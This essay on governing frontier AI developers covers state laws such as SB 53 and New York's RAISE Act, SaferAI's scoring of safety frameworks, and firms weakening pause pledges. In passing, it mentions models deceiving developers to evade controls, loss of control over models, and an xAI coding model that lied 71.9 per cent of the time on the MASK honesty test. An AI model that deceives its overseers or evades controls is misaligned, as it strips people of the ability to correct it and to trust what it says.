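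Courts judge reasonableness every day. When they decide whether a driver took reasonable care, they have precedents and ordinary practice to compare the driver with, usually an injury that has already happened, and the authority to settle the question. A private accreditor looking at the first release of a new kind of model has almost none of this. A legal ban could still be worthwhile, because courts might gradually give it a definite meaning. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that duties of this kind would give the public "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public".

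There are also extreme cases that everyone would condemn, such as a company releasing a model with no safeguards after its own tests show that the model can guide a novice to a working biological weapon. A narrower norm covers this case by forbidding a developer to release a model that exceeds a limit the developer set in advance, unless the safeguards it promised are in place. An assessor with access to the test results can check compliance, and a company would find it hard to defend breaking its own rule. The weakness, as with safety frameworks generally, is that the company chooses the limit.

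### New York's attempt at a ban

New York's legislature tried the broader version in the RAISE Act, which, as passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025) describes a similar ban in California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

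New York has dropped its ban on unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. That version repealed the original article and replaced it with one that doesn't include the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal "perhaps the most significant change".

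Hochul's stated reason was vagueness. Her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), said the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The quoted passage describes the bill as a whole and does not single out the ban, though the complaint fits the ban well. An assessor would have roughly the same complaint about the fifth candidate.

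Politics probably mattered too. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reports that an industry group had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York, and that a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had launched an advertisement against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. One of her anonymous sources guessed that the fund had scared Governor Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions, and Bores had himself held a fundraiser for her. Alternatively, the ban may have disappeared simply because California's SB 53 didn't have one. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a draft nearly identical to that law.

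Lapowsky pointed out that Hochul's draft would not stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed the developer's own tests. The final act is slightly better because a large developer must comply with its published framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The act therefore bars a large developer from releasing a model that failed a test if the developer's own framework forbids the release.

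### How older fields draw the line

In 2001, an Institute of Medicine committee drew up principles for accrediting human research programmes. The organisations varied so much that a single set of standards seemed hard, perhaps impossible, to write, and AI assessors face the same difficulty. The committee concluded that an organisation's activities should determine which standards apply to it. It also asked, but did not settle, whether an organisation must meet every standard to be accredited or only do well overall.

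The committee wanted standards to turn widely accepted principles, such as those in the Belmont Report, into procedural requirements with a stated rationale. Its eleven goals for an accreditation scheme include voluntary consent, fair recruitment and the disclosure of financial conflicts. An assessor can check most of these from documents and interviews. But the first goal, that research should be expected to yield enough knowledge to justify using human volunteers, is as open to dispute as "unreasonable risk". The scheme can include this goal only because a review board judges each case and the accreditor can then assess the board.

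Standards can themselves specify which practices are the minimum, as they do in animal research. AAALAC International accredits animal laboratories using the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, a handbook published by the US National Research Council (eighth edition, 2011). The *Guide* uses "must" for duties and "should" for strong recommendations that a laboratory may depart from if its circumstances justify another approach. A laboratory must have a disaster plan, for example. An AI scheme could state that developers "must" test a new model's hacking ability and "should" use outside testers. A company that did all its testing internally would then have to explain why, but wouldn't automatically fail.

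The handbook also separates engineering standards, which prescribe a method, from performance standards, which prescribe a result, much as Coglianese and Lazer did for government rules. For the ventilation of an animal room, an engineering standard might require a set number of air changes an hour, which an inspector could check with a meter. A performance standard would require air that keeps the animals healthy. This suits unusual rooms and species better, but it requires an inspector who can recognise healthy air.

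An engineering standard for AI might require 200 hours of red-teaming before release. That would be easy to verify, but a company could fill the hours with weak attempts. A performance standard might require enough testing to find whatever a skilled attacker could find in a month. This is closer to what matters, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether a company had met it. An engineering standard works better as a pass-or-fail minimum, as long as someone revises it often.

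B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies companies as "B Corps" for their social and environmental conduct, recently changed how its minimum requirements combine. Under the old rule, described in Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*, a company needed 80 points out of 200 across five areas, with no minimum in any one area. The Grocer wrote that companies could "perform terribly" on human rights or climate change if they did well elsewhere.

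In April 2025, after four years of consultation, B Lab replaced the total score with requirements on each of seven topics. Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as 'complete reimagining' of certification* (2025) reports that B Lab had received more than 26,000 pieces of feedback. Requirements now vary with a company's size and sector, so the minimum can differ between a small shop and a multinational.

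The old rule for B Corps let strength in one area offset weakness in another, which would be worse for AI than it was for them. If a developer stores its most dangerous model on a poorly protected server, a thief could steal the whole model no matter how good the developer's published reports are. Each duty should therefore have its own minimum, and assessors can reward stronger performance above it.

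### The minimums now applied

Most of the minimum requirements for frontier developers have come from four sets of rules. The first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, is now mainly of historical interest. The companies promised to publish frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk, but no regulator could penalise a company that broke its promise.

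The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Providers can use the code to show compliance, and those that don't sign must satisfy the law in some other way.

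California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and place their strictest requirements only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

The table compares the four and marks each duty as procedural or outcome-based.

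| Duty | Kind | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Procedural | Yes, and publish it | Yes, for the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it |
| Assess severe risks before release | Procedural | Yes | Yes, including tests of the model | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes, under the developer's own framework |
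| Report on each new model | Procedural | Promise to publish abilities and limits | Full report to the AI Office | Public report | Public report |
| Involve outside evaluators | Procedural | Explain whether and how outsiders take part | Yes, with exceptions | Describe their use | Describe their use |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | Procedural | Yes | Yes, to a stated security goal | Describe and follow own practices | Describe and follow own practices |
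| Report serious incidents | Procedural, though usually a harm triggers it | No specific duty | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Procedural | No specific duty | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel at large developers | No specific duty |
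| Hold back a model above a risk limit | Partly outcome-based | Yes, above the company's own limit | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable | Only if the developer's own framework says so | Only if the developer's own framework says so |

Nearly every duty is procedural. Only the last row contains duties for which a model's measured abilities could determine whether the company complied, and in every column the company chooses the limit or the criteria. In Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but some have since weakened that promise in their own frameworks.

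Small differences in wording can matter to an assessor. City & State reports that New York's legislators changed Hochul's draft so that a framework must explain "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, rather than just how it "approaches" them. A company could satisfy the weaker wording by describing only its general philosophy. The final act lists ten subjects, including the protection of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they agree on another schedule.

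New York also has a broader trigger for incident reports than California, because the 72 hours begin once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But the act defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model each count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The only incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

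Under this definition, a developer would have no duty to report that criminals had stolen a frontier model if nobody was hurt at first, even though the authorities would want to know immediately. *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025) records that California's legislators narrowed their bill in the same direction. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), a federal bill, instead covers both theft and loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt.

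The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The fines may embarrass a company, and a public lawsuit over a false safety statement could drive away customers, but a developer with billions at stake in a launch could easily afford to pay.

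### Whether a low floor does harm

Critics of shared minimums argue that a standard everyone can accept is bound to be too low, and that companies can then advertise meeting it as proof of safety. A low minimum may also prevent a higher one. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" but would "suddenly become the ceiling" if New York copied it. The worry is more serious at the federal level, where a weak national standard could override stronger state laws.

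Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak minimum can make a product less safe than no minimum. In their model, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI and brings it to safety level $\beta_0$. A specialist company then adapts it for one use, such as medicine, and can raise its safety to $\beta_1$. Safer products earn more money, which the companies share, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

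In the simplest case, the product earns $\beta_1$ and the two companies split it equally. Each pays the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are:

$$U_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

Here $U_G$ is the generalist's profit and $U_D$ the specialist's. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, the final safety level is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

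Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach a safety level of at least 0.4. The product's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the generalist can do nothing and leave the specialist to supply all the required safety. The specialist complies and stays in business because it still makes a small profit of 0.04. The generalist prefers this outcome because it earns 0.2 rather than 0.1875.

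Laufer and colleagues prove that, in every game of this type where both companies get some of the revenue, at least one weak floor on the specialist backfires. They also show that well-placed floors can help. In this example, if the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, the final safety level doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25. Each company would like the other to invest more but can't rely on a promise, and regulation lets each count on the other's investment.

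The result supports the critics less than the paper's title suggests. The backfiring theorem concerns floors on specialists alone, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the developers of the underlying models. In the paper's numerical example with three specialists, a floor on the generalist alone slightly improved safety in all three uses. The theorem is a better argument against rules that cover only the hospitals or banks that adapt a model.

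The model also assumes that safety is a single number that a regulator can enforce, and that customers pay more for a safer product. The second assumption is plausible for a medical chatbot that could give wrong doses. It is much less plausible for catastrophic misuse, where most victims would not be customers. Most current legal minimums require disclosure and don't set a level of safety. A developer might still relax its safety efforts after meeting them, but the paper doesn't show that it would.

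Meeting the minimum can make a company seem safer than it is, but an assessor can reduce this danger with little effort. It can publish a pass as a list of the duties the company met, with dates and evidence, and refuse to let the company call itself certified safe. It can also state that the minimum does not cover the disputed decision about whether to release a model. Even a low minimum has some value, because it catches companies that don't do what nearly everyone expects. New York's legislature found that the major developers already used safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough. A legal duty also lets the attorney general act against a company that ignores its framework when a launch is late.

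The critics have a better case against the particular minimums that legislators chose, some of which are lower than they had to be to win agreement. A requirement to report the theft of a frontier model before anyone is hurt passes all four tests, since someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can still want the police to know that criminals have stolen a model. Specific protection for whistleblowers also passes. California has it, but the March 2026 amendments removed it from New York's RAISE Act, so employees there must rely on more general laws.

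New York can raise part of its minimum without a new statute. The act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including for information after an incident, a power that Cooley notes California's agency lacks. Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers would then have to build something as well as disclose what they do. The rule-making clause mentions only reporting and publication as examples, so requiring a kill switch would probably need a new law.

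## Setting goals above the minimum and tracking whether they hold

A graded goal shows differences between safety frameworks that a pass-or-fail norm hides. All twelve companies with frameworks would pass a minimum that required only publishing one, but SaferAI's scores for those frameworks ranged from 8 to 34 per cent.

An assessor can also set a goal that no company meets yet. For example, none of the twelve frameworks stated what yearly probability of a disaster of a given size the company would accept. A scheme could make stating this probability a goal without failing the whole industry. However, a company loses little by missing a goal, and may lose even less by lowering it.

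### Where goals come from

An assessor can copy goals from older high-risk industries, take them from the best practice of any current developer, or work them out in consultation with the people they affect.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), takes most of its goals from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Standards from these industries don't drop when AI developers' safety practices get worse. But those industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which is a bad way to learn about the risks of biological weapons, and some of their methods may not suit AI at all. Stelling and colleagues accept that managing AI risk well may require practices that nobody has invented yet.

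Peer practice is a better guide to what is feasible. If one developer already has an outside firm check every year whether it follows its own framework, its rivals can't easily claim that this is impossible. But peer practice can't provide goals that no company meets. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Consultation gives the people affected by a goal a say in choosing it. One example is the Access to Medicine Index, which a Dutch foundation has published since 2008, usually every two years. It ranks about twenty of the largest research-based drug companies on what they do to get their products to people in poorer countries. The foundation revises its indicators after consulting drug companies, health campaigners, governments, investors and researchers. Many campaigners blame patents for high prices, and the companies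 reply that patents pay for research. Both sides can still accept an indicator that rewards a company for licensing a patented drug to makers of cheap copies for poorer countries, because the company keeps its patent and more patients get the drug.

A goal agreed in this way has more legitimacy than one a rater invents alone, and it can still exceed what most companies do. But the companies have an interest in choosing indicators on which they already score well, and they supply much of the data. Negotiation may also favour goals that avoid the hardest disputes. A company could grant several such licences and still price its newest cancer drug beyond what patients can afford. An AI scheme that consulted developers would have the same problems, and they would probably be worse because the developers hold so much of the technical knowledge.

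Older industries seem to be the best source of long-term goals for AI developers, while other AI developers seem to be the best source of the next step. Consultation is most useful when the choice of goal depends on value judgments, such as how much risk to accept.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues judged each framework against 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

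- Risk identification covers how a company finds the dangers its models might pose, including ones nobody has listed.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model had exceeded it.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and the monitoring of both.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks.

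Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, one that covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps gets 50, and one whose treatment is exemplary gets 100. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

One criterion is whether the framework defines, at least in words, the most risk the company will accept in each area. Meta got 75 per cent because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50 per cent because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no limit for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and got 10 per cent.

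This criterion counts for a third of a group, which makes up 80 per cent of a section, which makes up 35 per cent of a dimension, which makes up a quarter of the total. Its share of the overall score is therefore:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.80 \times 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.023$$

If Google DeepMind matched Meta here, its overall score would rise by about 1.5 points, from 20 to between 21 and 22 per cent. No single sentence in a framework changes the total much. This makes the score hard to game with little effort, but a serious omission can also go unnoticed in the average.

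Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was third with 24, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18. Other raters rank some of the same companies differently, partly because they look at more than the frameworks. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest disclosed in the study. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others reviewed it. The study includes the reasons and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 was scored too generously.

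Low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and a framework could score far below 100 per cent while being as good as anyone currently knows how to make it. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and companies may do more or less than that. They do not measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company can get credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

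### The peer ceiling

The best current practice is spread across many companies. To see how good a framework would be if it combined all of it, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and add these up using the usual weights. They call the result the "peer ceiling". If $s_{ij}$ is company $i$'s score on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's share of the total, then:

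$$\text{company score}_i = \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{peer ceiling} = \sum_j w_j \max_i s_{ij}$$

(A few criteria follow a slightly different rule, because a company can meet the same aim in more than one way.)

The oversight part of the governance score has two equally weighted criteria. The first is whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, and OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 per cent on it. The second is whether a body outside the board also provides oversight. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on this for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults on policy changes and which receives its main safety reports. Anthropic scored only 25 per cent on the first criterion, so its oversight average was 50 per cent, the highest of any company. A company with both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust would have scored about 83 per cent.

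Over all 65 criteria, the ceiling comes to 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. The table gives the published figures.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% | 11 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
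| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% | 33 points |

The ceiling for risk analysis looks like a mistake. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would be right only if OpenAI had the best score, or tied for it, on every criterion in that dimension, and Meta beat it on the criterion worked through above. The study's detailed table gives ceilings of 23 and 48 per cent for the dimension's two sections, which carry 35 and 65 per cent of its weight, so the weighted average is about 39 per cent. Using that figure would raise the overall ceiling to about 54 per cent and double the gap for risk analysis to 22 points, though that gap would still be the smallest and the one for governance the largest.

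Governance has the widest gap because good practice exists but few companies have adopted much of it. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company can copy them without solving any scientific problem. Several companies have copied one piece each. G42 has a management committee for risk and Anthropic has a designated officer, but most of the others have neither, so the median on both criteria is zero. In risk analysis, by contrast, no method exists for calculating the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem and risk analysis an innovation problem. This seems right, and it means that an assessor can fairly be stricter about governance than about risk analysis.

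The ceiling is a useful target for developers, but it is probably a little too high as an estimate of what one company could do. Scoring involves judgement, so taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select the ones where the scorer was generous. Adding companies can raise the ceiling but never lower it, even if the new ones are no better on average. Of the 65 top scores, 24 came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. Those companies may have good ideas that the leaders have overlooked, or they may find it easy to make ambitious promises because their models are not yet dangerous enough to test those promises.

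### From a pledge to pause to a roadmap

A developer that meets a goal this year can withdraw it next year. The most debated example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which said that its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. This was one of the few commitments in any framework that could have cost a developer a great deal of money.

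Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the pledge because of what the company saw as a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk to the world depends on all developers, so if a careful one stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

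The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models well enough to stop even attackers backed by leading states. That would probably mean security close to the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects at that point, but does not promise to reach the recommended level. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

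Two new kinds of document partly replace the pledge. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which Anthropic describes as public goals on which it will grade its own progress, not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must describe the company's models, the threats they might pose and the safeguards in place, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. They must also mention any roadmap goals the company missed. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

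The new policy still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But the policy includes no such promise for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects and the one in which commercial pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

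Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change, which he had led at Anthropic, by arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also acknowledged that the old policy had easily given the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy said that Anthropic employees had gone further, describing the policy in almost every conversation he had with them about it as an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

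The collective action argument is serious, since a pause by one company could achieve little if its rivals ignored it. But it is a weaker reason for removing the pledge than it seems, because the previous version already had an exception for this case. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception if the situation arose.

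Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also contains evidence for firm commitments. The company said that implementing its third safety level was feasible, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If other companies adopted the commitment because Anthropic did, some may also drop it now that Anthropic has.

The roadmap has a shorter track record. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that it had met two goals by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. An assessor can easily confirm that a project has started or that a report exists, but neither shows that the company's models are harder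 to steal or misuse. Where possible, goals in later roadmaps should specify measurable results, such as how often an outside team gets past the safeguards.

### Similar changes elsewhere

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relied on seven outside reviewers. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anyone can check the changes in wording, and in some cases Stelling and colleagues have done so. This matters because a reader might discount the reviewers' phrase "moving the goalposts", given that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of the reviewers share that concern.

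Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks were each scored before and after a revision. The table lists some of the changes that lost them marks.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI that greatly speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The comparison is with "historical rates", and the example is gone |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
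| Google DeepMind | Will update a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough) after red-teaming and changes to its threat models | May update it if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | May give outside experts fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases | May notify law enforcement |

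Google DeepMind's later version also allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, which the earlier version did not allow.

An early OpenAI framework included a dedicated team effort to find new kinds of risk and described its own list of risks as almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed had no such process and scored zero on finding unknown risks before release, though in it OpenAI still promised to halt development at its highest capability threshold. Meta also promised in its framework to stop development if safeguards failed, but its threshold depends on what other models can already do, so the promise could stop applying after a rival's release.

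### Telling adaptation from weakening

A developer should revise its framework when it learns something new. A threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong ability, and a developer that could never correct it would waste effort on useless tests. An assessor who penalised every change would also encourage developers to promise as little as possible at the start. But developers cite flexibility and learning when they weaken most commitments, so the assessor needs some way to distinguish these changes from revisions that reflect what the developer has learned.

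The simplest requirement is a change log, preferably with a marked-up copy showing every changed word. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features that frameworks share, but these plans are of little use to outsiders who can't tell what changed. Anthropic does this well, with a page that links to every version since 2023 and has marked-up copies for most of the later ones. Its version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth in less than five months, so such records are increasingly necessary.

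The assessor should then ask whether the company's reasons would have justified the same change if it had been comfortably meeting the old standard. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the extra days had allowed better testing and that the old schedule encouraged rushed work. This explanation is plausible, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would give the same one. An assessor could find out by comparing evaluations from before and after the change. The company adapted if the later evaluations did more to draw out what the models could do, but weakened the standard if they were just less frequent.

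The timing of a change can also be informative. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models at its third safety level, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. That same month, it applied the safety level to a model for the first time. The change may have been sensible, since insiders with high levels of access are very hard to stop, but a company that narrows a requirement just as it takes effect should expect questions. In Version 3.0, the company promises to try not to make roadmap goals less ambitious merely because it can't meet them. A good scheme would apply the same rule to all of a developer's commitments.

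If a rater changes its criteria every year, nobody can tell whether a company's score fell because the company got worse or because the test got harder. Stelling and colleagues keep their criteria constant, so the marks that Google DeepMind and xAI lost reflect changes in the frameworks. But fixed criteria can miss a change in the strength of a commitment, so the assessor still has to read the text. Anthropic got 100 per cent for specifying how often it tests its models, even after it doubled the interval between tests, because the criterion only requires a stated interval, not a short one.

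A numerical limit makes departures easier to notice. In 2025 xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released a coding model a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could dispute this only because the framework contained a number, rather than a promise to release only "acceptably honest" models. The case also shows why a limit should state which models it covers.

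Assessors should be most suspicious of standards that depend on what competitors do. Suppose two developers take turns revising their frameworks, and each allows itself up to 10 per cent more risk than the other. After ten revisions, the permitted risk could reach $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times its original level, even though neither company ever exceeded its rival's limit by more than 10 per cent. If the limit had been fixed, the first company to exceed it would have had to say so.

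The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. References to competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic, for instance, promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. An assessor can accept clauses that only tighten a commitment. For clauses that could loosen one, it should require the developer to report the absolute risk as well as the comparison, so that readers can see the total rising even when each company's addition looks small. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk rivals already pose.

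By these tests, Anthropic weakened its policy in version 3.0, though it did so unusually openly. It published the new text with a long explanation, and added reports and outside review that the old policy lacked. But it also removed a demanding promise before the situation that was supposed to justify the removal had arisen. An assessor using fixed criteria should give credit for the additions, deduct marks for the lost promise, and show the two separately so that the additions don't hide the loss.

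The law does little to prevent such changes, since New York requires developers to justify them but even a poor justification meets the requirement. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve any change, after consultation with the trust, but allows the company to publish the new version on the day it takes effect. An outsider might therefore not learn that a safeguard is no longer required until the day a model is released without it. An accreditor could prevent this by requiring a notice period for any change that loosens a commitment, and by judging each release against the version in force when testing of that model began.

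## Requiring a deliberative procedure where values conflict

An assessor has to look at how the company decided whether to release the hacking model, because neither a minimum norm nor a goal can settle that dispute, though following a proper procedure doesn't always make the result acceptable.

### When a fair procedure makes a fair result

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In one of these, perfect procedural justice, we know the right result and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. His example is a cake that several people should share equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, so he cuts equal slices to get the largest piece he can. Rawls thinks such cases are rare in practice.

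A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if he committed the crime and acquit him if he didn't, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this. A court can convict an innocent man even when everyone follows the rules.

In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure itself. If people voluntarily make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting division of the money is fair.

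A release decision is partly like a trial. How much the hacking model would help attackers is a question of fact, and good testing makes a correct answer more likely without guaranteeing it. The company must also choose how much risk to accept and whose losses matter most, and these questions may have no right answer. Unlike Rawls's gamblers, who chose to play, outsiders such as the hospital whose computers might go down never agreed to the risk, so a developer can't make it fair to them just by following its own rules.

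Rawls also points out that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. A division of money isn't fair merely because fair bets could have led to it. Similarly, if an executive decides alone to release a model and the staff later write up the reasons a committee might have given, the company should get no credit for deliberation, however good the reasons are.

### Accountability for reasonableness

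Health services constantly have to make this kind of decision. Annette Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, gives the example of an expensive chemotherapy that extends life by two months in about 60 per cent of patients with advanced cancer. The money could do more good elsewhere, but these patients have no other options. The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks justice requires protecting people's opportunities in life, and that health care matters because it protects them. But as *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* explains, he accepts that no principle of opportunity is precise enough to settle such cases.

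Daniels and the physician James Sabin therefore proposed a procedure, which they called accountability for reasonableness. It is based on the idea that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. It has four conditions:

1. Publicity: the public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
2. Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains that fair-minded people are those who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
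3. Revision and appeal: people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: the organisation itself or a public regulator makes sure that the other conditions hold.

A developer could meet the publicity condition by explaining why it released the hacking model and leaving out details that would help attackers. The relevance condition is harder to meet. A hospital manager could hardly accept a promise to investors of a June launch as a reason for putting her computers at risk. She might accept that defenders needed the model urgently, even if she would have decided differently.

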